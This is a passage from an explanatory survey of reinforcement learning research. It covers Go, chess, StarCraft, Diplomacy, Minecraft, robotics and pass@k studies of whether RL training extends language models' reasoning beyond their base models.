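The 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee doesn't show how much the human games had held that program back, because the network design had also changed. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately by training four networks on one fixed set of self-play games. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player 1,200 points ahead wins about 99.9% of games. If the gain carried over to the match, the new design alone would have made 100–0 the most likely score.

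AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. In January 2017, it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games did not limit it to human strength. AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network than in its first run and 40 days of training, then beat Master 89–11. This suggests that starting from human games may have done some lasting harm, but Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs and quick playouts, and Silver and colleagues report no run that differed only in its starting weights. They also trained a network to imitate human games, and self-play overtook it, but they did not go on to train that network with RL, so we don't know how much RL would have improved it.

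Search accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength even after training. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan and more than 2,000 points below the complete program. People who speak of the policy that surpassed human players usually mean the network and the search together.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

DeepMind generalised the method in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, asked whether AlphaZero had learned chess ideas that were new to people and whether people could learn them. They computed directions that separated the network's internal activations along lines of play the search had chosen from its activations along lines the search had rejected, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

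They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that network then found AlphaZero's moves in other such positions. They counted a concept as new if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did. Four top grandmasters first attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first.

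Four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and some of the improvement may come from practice with this type of puzzle. Answers also counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero. Still, the experts seem to have picked up ideas that carried over to positions they had not studied. A match result can't show this, because a program can beat people simply by calculating further and making fewer mistakes.

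### Where human games helped

In some games, programs have relied on human data. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, without seeing everything the opponent does. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate recordings of human games (Vinyals et al., 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). It then applied RL with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy, and also rewarded some agents for building things in the same order as human players. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, agents that made less use of the human data were much weaker.

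A likely reason is the number of possible actions. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) points out that earlier programs for StarCraft and the board game Diplomacy coped with huge numbers of actions by starting from human data. A program for another video game, Dota 2, instead used extra rewards hand-designed by experts. Both approaches used human knowledge to guide exploration. AlphaStar also played without tree search, so it could not correct a poor policy by looking ahead. Starting from human data made RL workable and still let AlphaStar surpass nearly all the players on the server, but the result doesn't show that it surpassed the very best.

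Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether a program could learn Diplomacy without human games. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all write their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk. A unit can support another player's attack, so players often have to cooperate even though only one can win. A player may have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn. In one position from the paper, exactly two sets of orders rescue Austria, and choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million tries.

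DORA, a program that plays Diplomacy, starts from random weights and, as in RLVR, can't learn from good actions it never samples. It therefore takes the orders it already rates highly and changes them for a few neighbouring units. It scores these variants with its value network and adds the best to its candidates. In a two-player version of the game, this raised DORA's rating from 927 to 1,023. Trying random legal orders raised it only to 956, because nearly all random combinations are useless.

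DORA was superhuman in the two-player version. In 26 games against top players, it scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But with seven players, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human data, scored 11.0%, below the equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game having several stable ways to play. When two players attack together, one has to move and the other has to support exactly that move. Either player can take either role, but they have to agree on who does what. DORA had learned conventions that worked among copies of itself but fitted badly with those SearchBot had learned from people. Even DORAs from separate training runs played badly with each other, and one playing against six copies of the other scored only 3% to 8%.

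A version that started from human play and used a similar training method scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. It did best when the team kept the human-trained policy fixed as the source of candidate moves during training and stopped training early. One copy of this version playing against six DORAs scored only 3.2%. The starting policy therefore had a lasting influence on which conventions RL arrived at. In this game, though, starting from human play was an advantage whenever the other players behaved like humans.

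### A penalty that kept play human

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often programs predicted human moves as training went on. A program that began from human games but was not constrained to stay close to human play drifted well away from it, as DORA did. This counts against the idea that starting from imitation must confine RL, though in this case the drift was harmful.

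Their new program, Diplodocus, includes a KL penalty towards a fixed policy that imitates people. For each player, the search balances the expected score *Q* against this penalty. It settles on the optimum given earlier for penalised RL, with the imitation policy as the reference, *Q* as the reward and λ in place of *b* as the penalty's strength. If one action is expected to score one percentage point more than another, its odds against the other are only about 10% higher than under the imitation policy when λ = 0.1. They are 2.7 times as high when λ = 0.01, and about 10⁴³ times as high when λ = 0.0001.

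Diplodocus sets the strength of the penalty, λ, differently for planning and for choosing its own moves. While it plans, it assumes that the players have values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. Players with higher values keep close to human habits, and those with lower values mostly pursue points. After the first turn, it chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to take the highest-scoring candidate. The penalty therefore mainly keeps the program's model of the other players realistic. Earlier systems such as AlphaStar had used similar penalties mainly to help exploration and reduce the experience they needed.

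Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs against 62 people in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The version of Diplodocus trained with the stronger penalty had an average score of 27% and ranked first by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The version trained with the weaker penalty averaged 26% and ranked third. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard error on Diplodocus's averages was 4 percentage points, and the best-rated human averaged 25% over 13 games, so the authors do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

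The penalty evidently mattered more than the human start, at least against a mixed population of programs, many of which had learned from human games. Against that population, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. A program with the same network design and a human start, but no penalty, scored 15%, and DORA scored 13%.

Game theory partly explains the contrast between Go and seven-player Diplomacy. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can aim for that strategy without any knowledge of people. When a game has more players and requires cooperation, no strategy has this guarantee, and the best action depends on what the other players usually do. Human data then contains information about the task itself that self-play cannot supply.

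### What games provide

Go and chess have several advantages for RL that most other tasks lack. The reward is exact because the rules decide who has won, so a program can't raise its score by producing something that merely resembles a win. The games are also quick to simulate. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in a few days, and its search could try a move, evaluate the consequences and return to the position to try another, which isn't possible with robots or in most real projects.

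Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Even when two Go players move at random, one of them wins, so there is something to learn from the first game. Equal players each win about half the time, so a group of eight games would all have the same result less than 1% of the time. As the policy improves, so does its opponent, and the task gets harder at the pace the policy learns. To keep the opponent improving, AlphaGo Zero's training replaced the current best network only when a new one won more than 55% of 400 test games.

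RLVR on a fixed set of mathematics problems has a nearly exact reward, and each attempt takes little compute. Unlike self-play in games, though, it has no opponent matched to the policy's strength, so a hard problem stays just as hard when the policy is weak. Self-play methods in which the model also sets the tasks are an exception.

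## Can a policy do better than the people it learned from?

Most tasks lack the exact rules and evenly matched opponents that make self-play work, so developers often start from recordings of people. A policy trained on such recordings can still outperform the people in them, and imitation alone is enough for this if those people make different mistakes. RL can then improve the policy further if imitation has brought it close enough to a reward.

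### A vote among weak players

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, and only the first two networks outplayed everyone in their training data. The networks saw only the text of the games, without a board or the rules. Zhang and colleagues rated each network from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths. They report a rating of about 1500 for the first network in one passage of the paper and about 1450 in another.

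The two successful networks played at a sampling temperature of 0.001. Sampling at temperature *T* usually means raising each option's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so they add up to one. If a network gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, it plays the first one 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 90% of the time at 0.1, and practically always at 0.001.

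To see why this helps, take three players who each go wrong in a different position.

| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each player gets two positions out of three right. A perfect imitator of the group gives the right move a probability of two-thirds in every position, so at a temperature of 1 it also gets two out of three right on average. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, so it gets all three right.

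Now suppose that all three players make the same mistake in position 1 and play the other two positions correctly. Each player still gets two out of three, but the most common move in position 1 is now wrong, so the imitator also gets two out of three at any temperature. Lowering the temperature can even make the imitator worse. If every player makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the imitator avoids it 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost never at a temperature near zero.

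Zhang and colleagues prove that some such change in sampling is necessary in their setting. If *k* players contribute equally to every position, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 has an average reward of

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed its largest member, so an imitator that only matches the players' average can't beat the best player. At all sufficiently low temperatures, however, the imitator provably beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most probable move would. The proofs assume unlimited data, a network that can fit the data perfectly, and training data that cover every position in the test. Real chess breaks the last assumption after the opening, when most positions are new, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

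An imitator can outperform a player even when it learns from that player alone. Suppose the player picks the best of ten legal moves half the time and otherwise moves at random. The best move then has a probability of 55% and each of the others 5%, so the imitator plays perfectly at a low temperature. An imitator can also outperform a group of specialists. If three players each play perfectly in a different third of the positions and choose randomly among ten moves elsewhere, each gets 40% right overall. An imitator that learns the average of the three gives the best move a probability of 40% in every position and each alternative about 7%.

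Real players don't blunder at random, so the gains in chess were smaller. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the network with a cap of 1000 and used Stockfish to compare its low-temperature moves with moves sampled at a temperature of 1 in the same positions. The low-temperature moves raised the network's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, and by more than five percentage points in some positions. They also matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. The large gains came in relatively few positions, as expected if the vote mostly removes occasional blunders.

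The researchers suggest that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because those players' moves were less varied. They think a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Recorded moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating cap rose, which supports this explanation, but the measurement excludes most middlegame positions because they appear only once in the data.

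Voting can only select moves to which the network already assigns high probability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues call this kind of voting *denoising* and describe two other ways for an imitator to beat its sources. They tested all three by training language models on their artificial experts' sentences about invented facts.

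In the denoising test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The right answer only had to be more common than any single wrong answer, and the wrong answers were spread over many names. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' level.

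*Selection* can work even when non-experts share a misconception, as long as people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of statements right in their own subject and 30% in the other's. On a test split equally between the two subjects, each scores 60%. If each writes half the text on each subject, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 also scores 60%. If the person who knows each subject writes 90% of the text on it, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, without needing a lower temperature.

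For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the imitator can beat both at a temperature of 1 only if

$$\text{average over questions of } \left[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\right] > 0$$

Here *r* is how well an expert does on a question and *g* is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. The product is positive when the better expert writes more. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on both subjects, and it would be zero if both people wrote equally often about everything.

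The experimental results were consistent with this. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept to their own areas. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

*Generalisation* covers the questions mentioned earlier that need one fact from each of two experts. When the training data included all 80,000 examples of two-step facts within single areas, a one-billion-parameter model answered 34% of the cross-area questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that uses simple statistical shortcuts. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right. It knew nearly all the single facts, so most of the difficulty lay in combining them.

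Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. In all three tests, the experts supplied every fact the model needed. To find something that none of its demonstrators knew, a policy needs another source of information, which in RL is the reward.

### From watching Minecraft to mining diamonds

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe and use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe. The player then has to find iron ore, smelt it in a furnace and make an iron pickaxe, which can break diamond ore. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, for the whole sequence.

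In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used human videos to get a policy started on this task. Online videos show the screen but not the player's key presses, so the team recorded about 2,000 hours of hired players' screens, key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy to imitate the labelled actions.

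The imitator was far weaker than people, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play while the hired players made 5.44. The team trained a second version, the early-game model, for longer on a subset of the same videos, which showed players starting in a new world. It made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the first, but the team saw no new skills.

They then trained three starting policies with RL, giving a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and limiting each episode to ten minutes.

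| Starting policy | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Some sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Imitator of all the videos | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Early-game model | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Human players, for comparison | Iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15%, diamond pickaxe in 12% |

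RL from random weights failed at the first step. A player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to get one log. A policy that pressed the button at random half the time would manage this about once in 10^18 tries. The OpenAI team argued that exploring by copying people is likely to be much more useful than acting at random.

After RL, the best policy obtained iron pickaxes and diamonds somewhat more often than the human players, but diamond pickaxes much less often. It went well beyond its starting policy and, on part of the task, beyond skilled people. This is only a loose comparison with its demonstrators, because the human results come from hired players and the policy learned mainly from other people's videos. Each RL result also comes from a single training run.

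The two imitators performed very differently after RL, even though the early-game model had seen no video that the other hadn't. The videos included players smelting iron, but Baker and colleagues think RL from the first imitator stalled because it was too unlikely to smelt, even when it had the ore and the furnace. In this case, whether the human data contained a skill mattered less than whether the starting policy used it often enough for RL to reward it. Further imitation of familiar videos evidently made smelting more likely, although its effect had looked modest before RL.

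### Keeping human habits, then letting them fade

RL can destroy a useful skill before the policy has had a chance to earn a reward with it. While the Minecraft policy learns to chop wood, changes to its weights can make it forget how to craft tools, which it will need later. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. To prevent it, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the imitator:

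$$\rho \sum_a \pi_0(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Here π₀ is the imitator, π is the policy in training and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one in DeepSeek's algorithm. It becomes very large if the policy almost stops doing something that the imitator often does, so it is well suited to protecting skills that have not yet led to reward.

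Without the penalty, RL from the early-game model stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the policy obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Staying close to human behaviour therefore helped the policy discover more. RL often includes a bonus that encourages a policy to act randomly when it has no reason to prefer any action. Baker and colleagues replaced that bonus with the penalty, which encouraged the policy to do what people do instead.

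A permanent penalty has a cost, however. Take a single choice in which the imitator succeeds with probability *p* and success earns a reward of 1. If *s* is the trained policy's success rate, the objective, leaving out constants, is

$$s + \rho\left[p\log s + (1-p)\log(1-s)\right]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$s^2 - (1-\rho)s - \rho p = 0$$

If the imitator succeeds 1% of the time, the best achievable success rate is 10% at ρ = 1, 80% at ρ = 0.2 and 98% at ρ = 0.02. At ρ = 0.2, the policy still fails about one time in five because the penalty for abandoning the imitator's most common behaviour is too large. These percentages don't carry over to Minecraft, which has long sequences of actions and differently scaled rewards, but Baker and colleagues ran into the same trade-off there, as a high ρ kept the policy from pursuing the reward properly and a low ρ didn't protect its skills.

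The solution was to start the penalty's weight, ρ, at 0.2 and multiply it by 0.9995 after every training iteration. The penalty then halves about every 1,400 iterations and falls below 1% of its starting value within 10,000. The imitator guides exploration early on, when the policy has learned little about the rewards. Later, the policy can move as far from human behaviour as is needed to earn more reward.

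### Diamonds without human data

Baker and colleagues described tasks like theirs as impossible to learn from scratch with RL. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) then presented DreamerV3, a program that found diamonds without any human recordings. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but even at the end of training only 0.4% of episodes produced one.

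DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. A second network estimates how much reward will follow. The policy trains on sequences of about 15 steps generated by the world model, so the program can learn a lot from each stretch of real play. In tests on 14 tasks, its performance depended mainly on training the world model to reconstruct the program's observations. That training continues even when no reward arrives, which is useful in a game where rewards are far apart.

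The two Minecraft projects differed in much more than their use of human data.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | About 70,000 hours of labelled video, plus the hired players' recordings | None |
| Longest episode | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Crafting | The policy drags items around menus with a mouse | The policy picks a ready-made crafting action |
| Breaking blocks | The policy holds the button for the normal time | Blocks break faster |
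| Experience during RL | About 14 billion frames | 100 million steps |
| Episodes with diamonds | Almost 20% | 0.4% |

DreamerV3 also received a list of the items it was carrying, as well as the screen image. The journal version of the work, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, explains that a policy acting at random could not realistically learn to hold a button for hundreds of consecutive steps, so the team sped up block breaking to focus on the game's other difficulties. But holding the button was one of the main things Baker and colleagues' policy learned from people.

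The easier controls clearly mattered. PPO, a standard RL algorithm, reached about five of the 12 rewarded items on average when Hafner and colleagues trained it from scratch in their version of the game. In Baker and colleagues' version, a closely related algorithm could not reliably collect the first item. But the controls don't fully explain DreamerV3's results, since it reached about nine items on average and none of the three other algorithms in the comparison found a diamond.

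DreamerV3 also relied on some human knowledge. It earned a point for each of 12 items, from the first log to the diamond, so it could learn from the reward which intermediate steps were worth taking. Rewarding only diamonds would have been a much harder test of discovery.

The difference between 20% and 0.4% therefore doesn't measure the value of demonstrations. The comparison between starting policies in *Video PreTraining* is better evidence. RL mined diamonds when it started from a policy trained on human videos, but failed at the first log without that training. DreamerV3 shows that RL can learn to mine diamonds without demonstrations if the controls are simpler and the algorithm uses its experience well. Each DreamerV3 run used one GPU for about nine days, while pre-training the largest imitator in *Video PreTraining* took 720 GPUs about nine days.

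### Robots that depart from their demonstrations

DreamerV3 also learned 20 simulated robot tasks, including walking and handling objects, without demonstrations and with a limit of one million steps. This kind of practice is slow and risky on physical robots, so developers often begin with a *vision-language-action model*, a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. They usually train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, and some then apply RL, often in simulation.

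*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) used this approach with a reward that depended only on whether the robot completed the task. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. The demonstrations showed the robot gripping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After RL, the policy sometimes pushed the can into place instead, which earned the same reward.

The demonstrations did not include pushing, so this result counts against the idea that RL can only reproduce methods demonstrated for the task. But the policy may have needed little exploration to find it. A robot that reaches for a can and slightly misses will sometimes knock it along the table, so the starting policy's own errors could have produced the first successful pushes. Vision-language-action models are also trained on large collections of other robot recordings before they are trained on the demonstrations for a particular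 task. Those collections may include pushing, in which case RL transferred a known movement to a new task. The behaviour was also not new to people, who often push things across tables.

### Demonstrations that lower performance

Human recordings also contain habits that are useless to a policy. Minecraft players press no key and don't move the mouse in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting for something or have taken a break. Early in their project, Baker and colleagues found that their imitators did nothing far more often, in many cases more than 95% of the time. A likely reason is that the screen barely changes after an idle frame, and in the recordings one idle frame often follows another, so an imitator that goes idle tends to stay idle.

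The team measured how much idle time hurt the imitators by training them on the same kind of data with different amounts of it removed. Removing idle time generally raised the crafting rate for every type of item the team tracked. Removing only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than removing all of them. These measurements come from imitation alone, so they don't show how much of the problem RL could have fixed.

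Skilled demonstrations can also be a poor start for RL if they serve a different goal. Baker and colleagues hired players to spend ten minutes building a simple house, then trained the original imitator further on the recordings. The resulting policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original imitator and also learned to make wooden and stone tools. The model trained further on early-game videos made only 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the original. Yet in preliminary experiments, the early-game model, despite its weaker crafting, was the better starting point for RL towards a diamond pickaxe. One possible reason is that the house-building recordings taught the policy to spend its time on wood, sand and dirt near the surface, while diamonds lie deep underground.

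## Does reinforcement learning let a language model solve problems its base model cannot?

New abilities are harder to detect in a language model than in a Minecraft policy that starts mining diamonds after RL. A language model that answers a mathematics problem correctly after RL may have been able to answer it before, perhaps once in every few hundred attempts. Several groups have therefore given models hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. The trained models usually solve more problems with one attempt, but their starting models usually catch up and often overtake them when both get many attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a limit of RL or a weakness in the measure.

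### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

The best-known comparison of base models with their RL-trained versions is by Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested models that other teams had trained. For mathematics, they used the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL versions were trained on school word problems and competition problems. Yue and colleagues gave both versions the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the small competition sets and usually 128 on the larger ones.

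On all six mathematics benchmarks, the RL models led when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Two RL models known for high AIME 2024 scores led by nearly 30 points on that benchmark with one attempt, but they also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning, so they were not strictly base models.

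Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They kept another 821 problems from the collection for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
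| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about three percentage points. On the test problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. In the later steps, the model seems to have learned mainly about the training problems, at the expense of others.

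Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms. At 256 attempts, all six runs solved between one and six more problems than the base model on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems. One algorithm, Reinforce++, was also ahead by about half a point on both sets of Omni-MATH problems. Differences this small could be chance, but they don't fit the paper's statement that base models "consistently surpass" RL models as attempts increase. In these runs, moderate RL left coverage roughly unchanged, and longer training with GRPO reduced it.

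### Checking the problems and the reasoning

A model can gain some problems and lose others without changing its overall score, so it helps to compare which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model solved 19 of the 23 that the starting model had solved, plus one that it had not.

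A model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues then read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed the problems that looked easy to guess. The base model had valid solutions to five of the six remaining hard problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the RL model to four of six.

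These checks are good evidence that a base model can reason its way to answers it rarely gives. They are much weaker evidence on whether it can solve *more* problems than the RL model, because the two models differ by a single valid solution in each test.

The team also asked whether the RL model's answers would look unusual to the base model. They measured *perplexity*, which for an answer of *T* tokens is

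$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{problem})^{-1/T}$$

Here *P* is the probability the base model gives to the whole answer. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. On two AIME problems, the base model had about as low a perplexity on 16 answers from the RL model as on its own most typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the RL model's reasoning.

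Two problems are a small sample, and an average over a long answer can hide one very unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has a perplexity of 1.20, and the probability of one decisive token then falls to a millionth of its former value. The perplexity rises only to about 1.22, although the base model is now a million times less likely to write that answer. Low perplexity shows that the answer resembles text the base model usually writes, but the base model might still never produce the decisive step.

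### Gains and losses, problem by problem

Wu and colleagues used far more attempts and recorded, for each problem, whether the starting model, the RL model, both or neither produced at least one accepted answer. For most models, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics problem. With 8,192 answers each, the 1,547 problems require about 12.7 million answers per model.

Much of *The Invisible Leash?* concerns ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for unusually long. According to Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, the ProRL team argued that earlier studies had stopped RL after a few hundred steps, too soon for new abilities to develop, and that longer training lets a model reach new kinds of solution. *The Invisible Leash?* has eight authors, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, so the less favourable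 results below don't come from a rival group.

| RL model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
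| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model in the table lost more problems than it gained. Some changes would occur even without training. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it will solve it in only about 63% of runs of that length, so two runs of the same model would give different results nearly half the time. But chance is as likely to produce a gain as a loss, so it can't plausibly explain 48 gains against 175 losses, though it could easily explain Phi-4's 16 gains against 23 losses.

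The starting models were also strong, which left few new problems for the trained models to solve. The starting model for the second ProRL version had solved 2,563 problems and missed 841. The trained model solved fewer problems in total, but it gained problems at nearly the rate it lost them. It solved 5.7% of the problems its starting model had missed and failed on 6.8% of those the starting model had solved. In mathematics alone, it gained 6.6% and lost 4.4%.

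ProRL, AceReason and Skywork all began from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so *starting model* is more accurate here than *base model*. These models had already learned long chains of reasoning from R1, a stronger model that had been trained with RL. The comparisons show what further RL adds to such models, and RL on a raw base model might add more or less.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar turnover. During ordinary RLVR, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a growing number of others. When the researchers restricted updates to problems on which all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, whereas restricting updates to problems with more successes could lower it. They argue that a falling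 pass@256 can therefore hide real progress, because training too much on problems the model already solves lowers it whether or not the model is learning to solve new ones.

### Puzzles where ProRL kept its lead

Wu and colleagues' totals leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles used in ProRL's training. Some of the clearest gains and losses are on these puzzles.

| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
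|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| BoxNet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| One-dimensional ARC | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power function | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

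In graph colouring, a model has to give each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. On the hard set, RL raised the model's success rate from about one attempt in eight to almost every attempt. This is a large practical improvement, but the starting model could already colour every graph given enough attempts, so RL did not increase the number of graphs the model could solve.

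ProRL kept its lead on larger graphs, on BoxNet and on one-dimensional ARC, where a model infers a rule from examples and applies it to a row of digits. Part of that lead may come from answer formats. BoxNet answers, for instance, must follow a strict list structure, and the starting model often wrote reasonable answers that the checker rejected for their format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more formats, so their scores aren't comparable with ProRL's original ones. ProRL still led on all three puzzles after these changes, but it may also have become better at finishing an answer in an acceptable form.

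Their other suggested explanation is composition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practice on solvable problems brings long solutions within reach.

By contrast, on leg counting, where the model adds up the legs of a list of animals, ProRL solved 30% of the puzzles within two attempts and still only 30% after 1,024. The starting model matched it after 128 attempts and solved more after that. ProRL appears to have converged on one way of answering that works for some of the puzzles and repeats the same mistakes on the rest.

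### What pass@k can get wrong

Guessing becomes a serious problem when a model gets thousands of attempts, because 8,192 blind guesses at an AIME problem would almost certainly include the right answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in that many attempts, while ProRL solved 83.3%. The starting model's final answers were also more varied, which makes hitting the right one by accident more likely, so some of its lead could come from guessing.

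Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests. Most questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, have ten options. Yao and colleagues report that a base model solved 78.1% of them within 16 attempts and 91.6% within 64, while a version trained with GRPO solved 76.9% and 83.7%. Random guessing would solve about 81% and 99.9%, so the base model's lead at 16 and 64 attempts is not evidence that it reasons better.

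Guessing can't explain all of the results, because it hardly helps with programming problems. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, the first version of ProRL gained 10 problems and lost 21. This sample is smaller than the one for mathematics, but the result is in the same direction.

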